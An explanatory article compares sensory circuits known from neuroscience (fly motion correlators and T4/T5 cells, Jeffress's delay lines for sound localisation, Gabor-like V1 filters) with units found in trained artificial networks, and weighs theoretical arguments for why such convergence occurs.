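# Artificial networks that rediscover circuits known from sensory neuroscience

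## Three sensory circuits that neuroscience described first

An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple, connected arithmetic elements. Engineers train these networks on tasks such as naming the object in a photograph, estimating how a scene moves across a camera, or using two microphones to work out where a sound came from. In several cases, researchers examining the trained networks have found parts that physiologists already knew from animals. Some networks trained on motion contain detectors much like a fly's, and some trained on images contain striped filters like those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Researchers have also compared networks that locate sounds with an old theory of how the brain compares the timing of signals from the two ears. Biologists use the word "convergence" when separate lineages independently arrive at a similar solution, and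 the word also fits separately produced networks, biological or artificial, that end up with similar parts or operations.

The explanations of these animal circuits took decades of recording, anatomy and mathematics to assemble. When a trained network resembles one of the circuits, researchers can't assume that the whole explanation applies to the network. How much of it applies depends on what the explanation contains, so this section describes the animal circuits in some detail.

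### Units, training and tuning

The basic element of an artificial network is the unit, a much simplified neuron. A unit takes in several numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neuroscientists have long used the same formula for real neurons, with the weights representing the strengths of synapses. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, call it the linear–nonlinear model and describe much of visual processing as a cascade of such steps. Units in an artificial network are usually arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, the same weights apply at every position, so a unit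 that detects a pattern in one corner has counterparts that detect it everywhere else.

Before training, the network's weights are random and its outputs are useless. Training requires examples with known answers and a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step.

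Suppose a unit has a single weight of 1, no nonlinearity, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6. Its output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of that error with respect to the weight is −16. With η = 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps move the weight towards 3. Training a large network applies the same arithmetic to millions of weights at once, over many examples. The engineer chooses the task, the examples, the loss and the layout of the connections, but nobody chooses the individual weights, so it is surprising to find a familiar circuit among them.

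Physiologists call the region and pattern of input that changes a neuron's activity its receptive field. A neuron's tuning is how strongly it responds as one feature of the stimulus varies, such as the direction of motion; the tuning curve of a direction-selective neuron peaks at its preferred direction. Both terms also apply to units in artificial networks. Physiologists often map a living neuron's receptive field by reverse correlation, in which they show the animal random flickering noise and work out which patterns tended to come just before a response. Researchers can do the same with a trained unit, and can also read its weights directly.

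### Motion from a delay and a product

A light-sensitive cell at one point in the eye responds the same way whether a bar passes from left to right or from right to left. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, list what any circuit needs to detect the direction: signals from at least two separate points, a difference in how the circuit filters those signals over time, and a nonlinear step that combines them. Without the nonlinear step, a circuit that delays one signal and adds it to its neighbour may give a strong, brief response for one direction and a weak, prolonged one for the other, but the total response over time is the same for both. Multiplying the signals, or applying a threshold to their sum, makes the total larger for the direction in which the signals overlap more in time.

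Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed the best-known circuit of this kind in 1956, after studying how a beetle walking on a spherical maze turned in response to moving patterns. Their detector, the correlator, multiplies one input by a delayed copy of its neighbour and subtracts the mirror-image product. If a(t) and b(t) are the brightness signals at two neighbouring points and τ is the delay, its output is

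R(t) = a(t−τ)b(t) − a(t)b(t−τ)

When something moves from a to b, the signal at b is a late copy of the signal at a. The delay aligns the two signals in the first product and moves them further apart in the second, so R is positive. For motion the other way, R is negative. *How Flies See Motion* (Borst and Groschner, 2023) traces the idea of comparing delayed neighbouring signals back to a scheme that Sigmund Exner published in 1894, which relied on the travel time of nerve signals. Hassenstein and Reichardt's version was purely an algorithm, with no reference to nerves, and so it gave exact predictions.

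The standard test pattern is a sine grating, a set of soft-edged stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. Let it drift from a to b, so that each point flickers at an angular frequency ω (2π times the number of stripes passing per second) and b lags behind a by a phase φ. With brightness measured from its average and the amplitude set to 1, a(t) = sin(ωt) and b(t) = sin(ωt − φ). The rule sin x · sin y = ½[cos(x−y) − cos(x+y)] then gives

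a(t−τ)b(t) = ½[cos(φ − ωτ) − cos(2ωt − ωτ − φ)]

a(t)b(t−τ) = ½[cos(φ + ωτ) − cos(2ωt − ωτ − φ)]

The terms that vary with time are identical and drop out of the subtraction. What remains is constant:

R = ½[cos(φ − ωτ) − cos(φ + ωτ)] = sin(φ) · sin(ωτ)

Van Santen and Sperling (1984), in *Temporal covariance model of human motion perception*, derived the general form, in which any linear filter may replace the pure delay. The filter's phase lag then replaces ωτ, and the output scales with the product of the amplitudes at the two points. Doubling the grating's contrast therefore quadruples the output.

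The phase φ depends on how far apart the inputs lie compared with the width of a stripe cycle. In the fruit fly, neighbouring facets of the eye point about 5° apart. With that spacing and a delay of 50 ms, a grating that repeats every 30° of the visual field puts the two inputs 5/30 of a cycle apart, or 60° of phase. At 4 Hz the delay amounts to a fifth of a cycle, or 72° of phase. The output is 0.866 × 0.951, or 0.82. The same calculation for other gratings gives:

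| Stripe cycle | Flicker rate | Speed | φ | ωτ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 4 Hz | 120° per second | 60° | 72° | 0.82 |
| 60° | 2 Hz | 120° per second | 30° | 36° | 0.29 |
| 60° | 5 Hz | 300° per second | 30° | 90° | 0.50 |
| 8° | 4 Hz | 32° per second | 225° | 72° | −0.67 |

The 30° grating at 4 Hz and the 60° grating at 2 Hz move at the same speed, yet one drives the detector almost three times as hard as the other, so the correlator's output does not measure speed alone. For any one grating, the output peaks at a fixed flicker rate, here 5 Hz, where the delay equals a quarter of a cycle. The speed that produces this peak therefore depends on the width of the stripes. Clark and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, point out that this odd prediction matches neural responses and behaviour in several animals. The match did much to persuade biologists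 that animals have something like the correlator.

The last row of the table shows an error that engineers call aliasing. When a stripe cycle is shorter than twice the spacing of the inputs, sin(φ) can turn negative, which gives the output the wrong sign. Blurring the inputs reduces this error. A fly's photoreceptor gathers light from a patch about 5° across. If its sensitivity falls off as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, each input keeps only a quarter of the contrast of an 8° grating, so the product falls to a sixteenth. Van Santen and Sperling were concerned with human vision, where such errors hardly occur, and they gave the detector wider receptive fields with a shape that prevents them entirely. To test the multiplication, they had subjects watch adjacent vertical bars whose brightness rose and fell, each with its own timing, and judge whether the pattern moved left or right. Adding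 a stationary pattern did not affect performance, as the formula predicts, and under suitable conditions performance followed the product of the brightness changes in neighbouring bars.

### Motion as a slant in space and time

*Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* (Adelson and Bergen, 1985) treats detecting motion as detecting slant in a plot of position against time. With position on one axis and time on the other, a moving bar traces a slanted stripe. A faster bar covers more distance in the same time, so its stripe leans further towards the position axis, while a stationary bar traces a stripe parallel to the time axis. A filter whose weights form slanted stripes in space and time responds most to motion that traces a stripe with the same slant.

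The output of a single filter of this kind swings between positive and negative as the pattern moves through it, even when the motion is steady. The motion energy model therefore uses two filters with the same slant, offset by a quarter of a cycle, and adds the squares of their outputs. Since sin² + cos² = 1, a steadily drifting grating produces a steady response. A second pair with the opposite slant measures motion in the other direction, and the model subtracts one total from the other. The result is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward motion and zero for a stationary pattern, and it is the same for a black bar as for a white one.

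Slanted filters are awkward to build from neurons because each position in the receptive field would need its own time course. Adelson and Bergen showed how to avoid this by combining two spatial profiles with two time courses. None of the four resulting combinations prefers a direction, but adding or subtracting them in pairs produces four slanted filters, two for each direction.

Multiplying delayed neighbours and squaring slanted filters are closely related operations. The sum p = a(t−τ) + b(t) combines an older signal from one point with a current one from the next, so it is a crude slanted filter, and q = a(t) + b(t−τ) is its mirror image. In the expansion of p² − q², the squared terms, such as a(t−τ)² and a(t)², have equal averages under steady stimulation and cancel, which leaves twice the average output of the correlator. Clark and Fitzgerald state the general result that, with suitable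 filters, the motion energy model and the correlator are identical, and that any motion energy model is a sum of correlators. This is part of why so many motion detectors look roughly like correlators. It also means that someone who measured only the average output could not tell which of the two arrangements produced it.

### T4 and T5 cells in the fruit fly

For half a century, nobody knew which neurons in the fly's brain implemented the correlator. Large neurons deep in the visual system, called tangential cells, behaved much like its final output, since motion in one direction excited them and motion in the opposite direction inhibited them. But they collect signals from hundreds of points, so the comparison between neighbouring points had to happen earlier, in cells too small for the recording methods of the time. Genetic tools eventually made these cells accessible. Borst and colleagues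 describe how calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow, identified the earliest direction-selective neurons in the pathway as two types with similar shapes. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, which prefer front-to-back, back-to-front, upward and downward motion, and every point of the fly's visual field has a full set.

The fly's visual system consists of columns, one for each of the roughly 750 facets of an eye, and electron microscopy has shown that a T4 cell receives input from three neighbouring columns in a row. According to Borst and Groschner, in the subtype that prefers rightward motion, a cell type named Mi9 supplies the input from the left column, Mi1 and Tm3 supply the centre, and Mi4, C3 and CT1 supply the right. In the subtype that prefers leftward motion the order is reversed, and in the other two subtypes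 the row runs up or down. The central inputs are fast, while the main flanking ones, Mi9 and Mi4, are slow. T5 cells follow a similar plan, with Tm9 on one side, Tm1, Tm2 and Tm4 in the middle, and CT1 on the other side.

The correlator has only two of these three inputs. The third comes from a variant that Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed in 1965 for the rabbit's retina, in which a delayed signal cancels the response to motion in the wrong direction. A T4 cell appears to combine the two mechanisms. In simplified form, it multiplies the delayed signal from one side by the undelayed signal from the centre, then divides by the delayed signal from the other side.

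How a T4 cell multiplies its inputs became clear only when physiologists recorded directly from the cell and its inputs. Mi9 is active in the dark and inhibits the T4 cell, which keeps the cell's electrical resistance low. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction reaches Mi9's column first and slowly silences Mi9. The inhibition lifts and the T4 cell's resistance rises just as excitation arrives from the centre. Voltage is current times resistance, so the same excitatory current now produces a larger voltage. An edge moving the other way first triggers inhibition from Mi4 and C3, which cancels the excitation that follows.

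The subtraction takes place elsewhere and requires less computation than in the original model. Inhibitory neurons pass the output of T4 and T5 cells to the tangential cells that prefer the opposite direction, so the fly doesn't have to compute each direction a second time. The correlator thus described the fly's computation well but didn't specify which parts carry it out.

### Sound and the delay between the ears

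A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. The difference between the two arrival times is the interaural time difference, or ITD, and for low-pitched sounds it is the main cue people use to judge horizontal direction. A simple formula, which Robert Woodworth published in a 1938 textbook, gives its size. It treats the head as a hard sphere of radius r with the ears at opposite ends. A distant source at an angle θ from straight ahead reaches the near ear early by a distance r·sin θ, and the sound must creep an extra arc of length rθ round the head to the far ear. Dividing the total by the speed of sound c gives

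ITD = (r/c)(θ + sin θ)

with θ in radians. For a radius of 8.75 cm and a speed of 343 metres per second, a source at 30° yields about 261 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) and a source directly to one side, at 90°, about 656 µs. The formula is strictly right only for high-pitched sounds. Aaronson and Hartmann (2014), in *Testing, correcting, and extending the Woodworth model for interaural time difference*, compared it with an exact calculation of how sound bends round a sphere and found that at 500 Hz it falls short by as much as 180 µs. Even so, the whole range stays below a thousandth of a second. People can nevertheless tell apart ITDs that differ by only 10 to 20 µs, though a single nerve impulse lasts many times longer.

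In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could do this. *Microseconds Matter*, a 2010 article, describes the circuit as a row of neurons connected to the ears by delay lines, which are nerve fibres of graded length along which signals take different times to travel. Each neuron performs coincidence detection, meaning that it responds most when its inputs from the two ears arrive together. If signals take a time d longer to reach a neuron from the left ear than from the right, that neuron fires most when the sound reaches the left ear d earlier. The position of the most active neuron therefore indicates where the sound came from.

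Written as a formula, with L(t) and R(t) for the sounds at the left and right ears, the average response of the neuron with internal delay d is

C(d) = mean of L(t−d) · R(t)

Engineers call this function the cross-correlation of the two signals. The row of neurons forms a graph of it, with one neuron for each value of d. If the right ear receives a copy of the left ear's signal that is late by the ITD, the graph peaks at d = ITD. For a pure tone, the graph is a cosine, ½cos(ω(d − ITD)), so it peaks again one full cycle away. This makes high tones ambiguous. A tone of 1,500 Hz repeats every 667 µs, so a source at 90°, whose ITD is 656 µs by Woodworth's formula, would drive the neuron with an internal delay of −11 µs just as strongly. That neuron corresponds to a source almost straight ahead. Jeffress's scheme has a separate row for each band of frequencies. Most natural sounds contain many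 frequencies, and their false peaks fall at different delays, but the true peak is at the same delay in every row.

In *A matter of time*, a 2007 review of the physiology, Joris and Yin regarded coincidence detection and internal delays of some kind as well established in the mammalian brainstem. Anatomists have found the graded delay lines in the barn owl, but whether mammals have them is disputed.

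The circuits for detecting motion and locating sound both delay one signal and compare it with another. One half of the correlator, a(t−τ)b(t), has the same form as the product L(t−d)R(t) inside Jeffress's average. The fly compares signals from two points in space over tens of milliseconds, while the auditory brainstem compares signals from the two ears over less than a millisecond. The circuits also use the product differently. The correlator has a single delay and subtracts the mirror-image product, so the sign of its output gives the direction of motion. Jeffress's circuit uses many delays in parallel, and the delay that produces the largest average indicates the sound's direction.

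### Striped filters in the visual cortex

The best-known circuit for recognising still images depends only on pattern and needs no delay. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Some of these neurons, which they named simple cells, responded best to a bar or an edge at a particular angle and place. They suggested that this response might arise because each simple cell collects signals from a set of earlier cells whose round receptive fields lie along a line.

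Later researchers treated the simple cell as a linear filter, a grid of positive and negative weights laid over part of the image, and looked for the mathematical function that best described the grid. Van Santen and Sperling recount this search. The physicist Dennis Gabor had shown that any signal can be described with waves that fade out at both ends. S. Marčelja noticed that the receptive fields physiologists had measured across cortical cells fitted Gabor's functions quite well. Daniel Pollen and Steven Ronner then found pairs of neighbouring simple cells in the cat that matched the cosine and sine versions of the same function. Van Santen and Sperling gave the inputs of their motion detector these same shapes to stop it from aliasing.

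In two dimensions the Gabor filter has the weights

g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²)/2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + ψ)

where u = x·cos α + y·sin α and v = −x·sin α + y·cos α are the image coordinates turned through an angle α. The cosine makes the stripes, with λ as the width of one cycle. The exponential makes them fade out from the centre: at a distance σ across the stripes their strength has dropped to 61 per cent, and at 3σ to about 1 per cent. The number γ sets how elongated the patch is. The phase ψ decides what sits in the middle. At ψ = 0 there is a bright stripe with a dark one on either side, which suits a thin bar, and a quarter of a cycle later the centre falls on the border between bright and dark, which suits an edge. If the stripes also drift over time, the formula describes the slanted filters of the motion energy model, and Adelson and Bergen used exactly this form in their ideal case.

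Neuroscientists first used the Gabor filter as a curve to fit the receptive fields of simple cells. Mély and Serre note that derivatives of a Gaussian curve also describe these cells excellently. A good fit describes the shape of a receptive field compactly, but it does not explain how the cortex builds the field or how the animal uses it.

### What might carry over to a trained network

An explanation of an animal's circuit makes several kinds of claim, and only some of them may be true of an artificial network. Clark and Fitzgerald, following the vision scientist David Marr, distinguish a computation's use to the animal, its algorithm, the processing steps within that algorithm, and its physical mechanism. They caution that a model optimised at one level need not be optimised at the others. A similar division gives four claims for comparing animal circuits with trained networks.

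T4 and T5 cells in the fly prefer four directions of motion at right angles to each other. Clark and Fitzgerald suggest that this preference may come from two features of what the fly sees: natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical structure than oblique, and the animal's own movement makes images flow across its eyes. A network trained on similar scenes could develop the same preference for the same reason, but a preference in a network trained on random dots would need a different explanation, even if its tuning curves closely matched the fly's.

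The operation the part performs is a separate matter. If a unit in a motion network acts as a correlator, we should be able to predict its response to untested stimuli. For example, it should respond more strongly to a 30° grating at 4 Hz than to a 60° grating moving at the same speed. A matching preference for rightward motion is far weaker evidence, because every rightward detector has that preference, whatever its mechanism.

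A third claim is about which parts and connections carry out the operation. In the fly, these are Mi9, Mi1, Tm3, Mi4 and the others, each in its own column. The multiplication depends on electrical resistance, and the subtraction depends on a separate set of inhibitory cells. A network could compute the same average output by squaring the sums of its inputs. A mechanism here means the parts, operations and connections that together produce a behaviour, so this network would share the fly's operation but have a different mechanism.

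The fourth claim is a prediction about what happens when a part is removed. When geneticists blocked T4 cells in flies, the flies lost their responses to moving bright edges but kept those to moving dark ones. Blocking T5 cells had the reverse effect. With both types blocked, tangential cells stopped responding to motion and walking flies no longer turned to follow a moving scene. Removing just the receptor through which Mi9 inhibits T4 cells makes them respond strongly to motion in many directions instead of one. The equivalent test in an artificial network is ablation, which means setting a unit's output to zero, running the task again and measuring what is lost. This takes seconds. The result can differ from the fly's even when the network's units have the same tuning as the fly's cells, for instance because other units carry the same signal.

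## The case that a shared problem produces a shared circuit

Some researchers expect most of the explanation for an animal's circuit to apply to a trained network that resembles it. They reason that a fly and a computer model that both judge motion from flickering points of light face the same geometry, and that if only a few designs handle it well, evolution and gradient descent will tend to arrive at the same ones. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) compares this convergence to the evolution of fins, which arose separately in several lineages of swimming animals and are alike in the ways that matter for swimming.

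### Why a direction detector multiplies

For motion, the argument is based on mathematics. In the 1970s Tomaso Poggio and Werner Reichardt asked what every motion detector must do, whatever its parts. They wrote the detector's output as a Volterra series, which extends the Taylor series to functions of signals that vary over time, as Potters and Bialek recount in *Statistical Mechanics and Visual Signal Processing* (1994).

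A simplified version needs only four numbers: the current brightness a and b at two neighbouring points, and the values a′ and b′ at the same points a short time τ earlier. As long as the signals are small, any smooth function of the four is close to

R = k + (a weighted sum of a, a′, b and b′) + (a weighted sum of their squares and products) + …

Let a pattern move from a to b in a time T, so that b(t) = a(t − T). For motion the other way, b(t) = a(t + T). Write C(s) for the long-run average of a(t)·a(t − s), which is the same for s and −s. The terms then have these averages:

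| Term | Motion from a to b | Motion from b to a |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or any single signal | unchanged | unchanged |
| a², a′², b², b′² | C(0) | C(0) |
| a·a′ and b·b′ | C(τ) | C(τ) |
| a·b and a′·b′ | C(T) | C(T) |
| a′·b | C(T − τ) | C(T + τ) |
| a·b′ | C(T + τ) | C(T − τ) |

Only a′·b and a·b′ depend on direction, and each multiplies one signal by a delayed copy of the other. If the output has to change sign when the motion reverses, these two products need equal and opposite weights, and everything else averages to zero, leaving the correlator. A real detector has access to many delays at once, which adds more products of the same kind and amounts to filtering the two signals before multiplying them.

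The detector doesn't need a part that multiplies. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum s = w₁a′ + w₂b, then applies the softplus function f(s) = log(1 + eˢ), a rounded version of a threshold common in artificial networks. When s is near zero, f(s) is about 0.693 + s/2 + s²/8. As in the motion energy model, the squared term supplies the product, here w₁w₂·a′b/4. Almost any curved response would do the same with a different constant. Clark and Fitzgerald note that Barlow and Levick's veto scheme reduces to a single multiplier in this way, and that a model of the T4 cell based on changing electrical conductances reduces to a correlator when its inputs are small.

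The proof covers only average responses to weak signals. The later terms in the series grow with contrast, so two detectors that respond alike to faint patterns may respond differently when contrast is high. Potters and Bialek also noted that the series shows only that the product is the simplest term that can signal direction. It does not explain why an animal should rely on that term, and it places no constraint on the filters.

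### The best estimate from noisy signals

They closed the gap by asking which calculation gives the most accurate answer. Their method is easiest to follow for a single number. Suppose a detector reads y = s + noise, where the signal s varies around zero with variance S, the noise has variance N, and both follow bell curves. The estimate of s with the smallest average squared error is

s_est = y · S/(S + N)

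When signal and noise are equally strong, the best estimate is half the reading. This estimate is too small on average for any given s, but it avoids the larger random errors of using the full reading.

In the full problem, a fly turns unpredictably in front of a pattern it doesn't know, and each photoreceptor adds noise. The best estimate of the turning speed is the average of all the speeds that could have produced the photoreceptor signals, weighted by their probability. Potters and Bialek couldn't solve this exactly, so they worked out the extremes of low and high noise. When noise dominates, they expanded the answer in powers of the signal-to-noise ratio. The linear term vanishes because contrast averages to zero, and the largest surviving term is a correlator. The statistics of the fly's turns, the correlations in the scenes and the noise in the photoreceptors now determine the correlator's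 filters.

When noise is negligible, the best estimate is close to a ratio of derivatives. If a pattern moves rigidly at speed v, its brightness is I(x, t) = F(x − vt), so ∂I/∂t = −v·∂I/∂x and the speed is −(∂I/∂t)/(∂I/∂x). Division is risky where the image is nearly uniform, because the denominator is then close to zero and a small error becomes a huge one. Potters and Bialek's formula avoids this. In simplified form it is

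v_est = −Σ(∂I/∂x · ∂I/∂t) / (c + Σ(∂I/∂x)²)

where the sums run over the visual field and c is larger for an animal that turns more gently. Writing G for the sum of squared gradients, the estimate for a rigid pattern works out at v·G/(c + G), the same form as S/(S + N). At G = 100c the estimate is 99 per cent of the true speed, and doubling the contrast, which quadruples G, hardly changes it. At G = 0.01c it is 1 per cent of the true speed, and doubling the contrast nearly quadruples it. The numerator is a product of a change over space and a change over time, and when G is small the denominator is almost constant, so the formula behaves like a correlator, including its confusion of contrast with speed. On this account the correlator's well-known errors are the price of keeping random errors down.

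Whether this matters to a fly depends on how noisy natural motion signals are. Sinha, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2018) measured this in *Optimal local estimates of visual motion in a natural environment*. They built a camera with 61 light sensors whose blur matched that of a fly's eye, attached gyroscopes to it and carried it on a half-hour walk in the woods. They then averaged the recorded rotation speeds for each combination of spatial and temporal gradient. The resulting estimator behaved like a correlator for most of the data and approached the ratio of derivatives only at large spatial gradients, which were rare. Their sensors were far less noisy than a fly's, so most of the uncertainty came from the scenes, and any animal or machine that judges motion from small patches of such scenes faces it too.

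The evidence from flies is less favourable to the full theory. Physiologists knew about the correlator long before anyone derived it as an optimum, and Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck conceded in *Features and dimensions* (2005) that the match hardly counts as a success. They wrote that the real test would be to see an animal switch from the correlator to the ratio of derivatives. Clark and Fitzgerald describe an experiment that looked for this switch by recording from fly neurons as gratings drifted past at a wide range of brightness and contrast. The neurons stayed correlator-like throughout. Perhaps a detector that changes its form is hard to evolve, or the signals a fly receives in nature are never clean enough to make the change worthwhile. Sinha and colleagues' measurements support the second explanation. If it is right, a network trained on clean artificial movies faces a different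 problem from the fly's, and its best solution should resemble the fly's less.

### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Most sensory tasks have no formula for the best solution, but Cao and Yamins offer a more general reason to expect convergence, which they call the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it. They define task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. In their example, a huge variety of networks can tell two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A network that can sort the photographs is therefore more likely to resemble a primate's visual system.

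Cao and Yamins support the principle with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success at difficult predictions would be a miracle if the theory captured nothing real. Networks trained only to categorise photographs predicted the activity of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain. Untrained networks did worse, as did layers paired with the wrong brain area and models with perfect knowledge of the object's category. Cao and Yamins conclude that the task must constrain the internal stages tightly enough to make brain and network alike.

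Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, and it is one as a claim about the size of the set of solutions. But even a small set can contain very different solutions, as when only −10 and 10 satisfy a condition. Cao and Yamins accept that this can happen. They also accept that a structure may owe its form to accidents in a lineage's history, and that we would then learn little about it from a trained network. They treat the strength of the constraint as something to find out for each task.

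This matters for motion and sound localisation, which look much simpler than naming objects. Cao and Yamins suggest that a simple goal can still constrain a network that is barely large enough to reach it, citing the small, apparently near-optimal circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading. By that reasoning, a small network should be more likely to converge on the fly's motion circuit than one with thousands of spare units.

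Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since proved that, under certain conditions, solutions to hard tasks must be alike. They distinguish two degrees of likeness. In weak alignment, each unit's input in one network is a weighted sum of the corresponding inputs in the other, plus a constant. In strong alignment, the units correspond one to one, apart from their scale. Two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinearity must also be strongly aligned. For example, weak alignment can be lost when the units don't correspond one to one. Suppose one network has units that receive x and y, while the other has units that receive x + y and x − y. Each network's inputs are weighted sums of the other's. If the nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, the first network's outputs bend along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, and the second's along the two diagonals.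 No weighted sum of the first pair of outputs can bend along the diagonals, so the networks are no longer weakly aligned.

The theorem applies to units whose nonlinearity the task uses. If a layer has 100 units and every adequate solution needs at least 80 of them, at least 80 per cent match individually. A further theorem assumes only weak alignment at the final layer and works backwards, layer by layer. It requires minimal networks, which roughly means that no unit duplicates what others provide, and it fails for an exceptional set of weights that a random choice would almost never hit. But training does not choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training avoids the exceptional set and whether real networks and brains are close to minimal. The theorems also compare networks made of the same kind of unit, so applying them to a fly takes an extra step that no theorem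 covers.

Researchers who inspected the insides of artificial networks came to a similar expectation. In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they named universality. They had found units that detect curves, among other features, in several image networks with different designs, but they called the claim speculative and the evidence largely anecdotal. If it holds, an explanation of one circuit is useful for every network that performs a similar task, and a circuit found in an animal is another instance of the same pattern. Yamins and Nayebi's review of later work on image networks supports a moderate version of the claim, in which separately trained networks match layer by layer and their individual units match better than chance.

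### Costs that single out one network

Even on a hard task, many networks compute exactly the same function with different weights. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that a few simple constraints select among them. They distinguish biological details that constrain the choice of algorithm from those that only support whichever algorithm the brain uses. Most details, including ion channels and the supporting cells called glia, probably belong to the second group. The constraints they consider most important are that firing rates can't be negative and that both activity and connections use energy.

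Their clearest example is a linear network, in which units only add weighted inputs. Such networks can compute the same function with very different internal activity. When training also penalises large weights, a practice called weight regularisation, the function determines the configuration. The smallest possible case has one hidden unit, with weight w₁ coming in and w₂ going out, and a task that requires the output to be six times the input. Any pair with w₁w₂ = 6 is perfect:

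| w₁ | w₂ | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 37 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 2.45 | 2.45 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.06 | about 10,000 |

Once the sum of squares counts as a cost, only the equal pair is best, apart from the same pair with both signs reversed.

With several hidden units, a penalty on squared weights still allows many equivalent ways of mixing the signals among them. Requiring activity to be non-negative removes most of this freedom. Suppose two neurons have to carry two independent quantities, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron carries one quantity, adding a constant of 1 keeps its activity from going negative, and the two neurons' average squared activity totals 2.67. If they carry the sum and the difference instead, each divided by √2 to keep the variance the same, the constant has to be √2 and the total rises to 4.67. Keeping squared activity low therefore favors having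 each neuron carry a single quantity. This result depends on the inputs. If the pairs of values filled a disc instead of a square, every mixture would give the same total.

Artificial networks often have units that can't go negative and a penalty on large weights, so Whittington and Dorrell's argument would explain why individual units, as well as whole populations, come to resemble neurons. They also describe a task in which a small change in the data changes the algorithm that networks learn. Four points belong to two classes that no single boundary could separate without an extra coordinate, which sets the classes apart by a distance Δ. Networks use the extra coordinate and need only two hidden units when Δ is large, but they give each point its own unit when Δ is small. A network trained on nominally the same task as an animal may therefore solve it differently if its version allows an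 easier solution. Whittington and Dorrell say that their thesis is far from substantiated. Most of their evidence concerns memory and navigation, and they single out vision as needing much more work.

### Efficiency as an explanation

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta defends a kind of explanation that doesn't depend on mechanisms. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) responds to David Kaplan's proposal that a model in neuroscience explains only if its parts map onto the parts of a mechanism. One of her counterexamples is the Gabor filter, whose shape matches the receptive fields of many cells in the visual cortex. Fitting the curve to a cell's responses doesn't explain why this shape is so common. Chirimuuta's explanation is that it encodes images efficiently.

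The reason is a trade-off. A filter that covers a tiny patch locates a feature precisely but can't measure the width of its stripes, while a filter that covers a large patch measures the stripes well and locates them badly. If Δx is the filter's spread in position and Δf its spread in stripe frequency, both as standard deviations of the squared strength, then

Δx · Δf ≥ 1/4π, or about 0.08

Gabor's functions reach this limit exactly when their cosine and sine versions are counted as a pair. Such filters suit a visual system that needs to know both where something is and how fine its detail is. The inequality is mathematical, so it holds for neurons, silicon and anything else that filters images.

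This explanation applies to an artificial network, though, only if the network was under pressure to encode efficiently. Cao and Yamins cite a well-known model by Bruno Olshausen and David Field that had to reproduce its input with as little activity as possible and developed Gabor-like filters. A network trained to name objects is not trained with that objective. Cao and Yamins add that such networks predict the responses of V1 neurons better than either the Gabor formula or the efficiency model. They conclude that V1 has its form because it supplies later stages that recognise objects. The two accounts differ on whether the shared problem is efficient encoding or object recognition, and finding a similar filter in a trained network does not settle the question.

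### If almost every detector is a correlator

The expansion argument implies that nearly every smooth direction detector, whatever its design, looks like a correlator when signals are weak. If so, finding a correlator in a trained network is only weak evidence that the network detects motion the way a fly does.

The objection is correct about the parts and connections, which the expansion leaves open, but it weakens the claim about the operation much less. If the mathematics requires any such detector to compute the product of delayed signals, then the explanation of why a fly's response to a faint grating peaks at a fixed flicker rate also applies to the network, and doesn't have to be inferred from a resemblance. Showing that the likeness goes further requires comparing properties that can differ between detectors. The filters are one such property, since Potters and Bialek's theory ties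 them to noise and scenery, while the expansion alone allows any filters.

In *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation*, Fitzgerald and Clark (2015) used flickering black-and-white patterns with correlations among three points in space and time but none between pairs. A correlator's average response to these patterns is zero, yet flies walking on a ball turned as if the patterns were moving. Fitzgerald and Clark then tuned five models to estimate the speed of moving natural photographs, without fitting them to the flies' behaviour. Four of the five predicted the direction and approximate strength of the turns. The fifth, which reshaped the brightness signals before an ordinary correlator, became much more accurate at estimating speed but failed to reproduce the flies' pattern of responses. This failure makes the four successes more informative because it shows that a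 reasonable detector could fail the test. It also shows that training for accuracy does not guarantee a fly-like detector.

### Predictions for trained networks

If the problem shapes the circuit, changing the problem should change the filters in a predictable direction. In one of Potters and Bialek's models, scenes stay correlated for a time τ, and the best estimator has a time constant of τ/√(1 + s), where s is the signal-to-noise ratio. This time constant is τ/2 at s = 3 and τ/10 at s = 99. A motion network trained on noisier movies should therefore combine signals over longer periods, and one trained on very clean movies should begin to divide by the spatial gradient.

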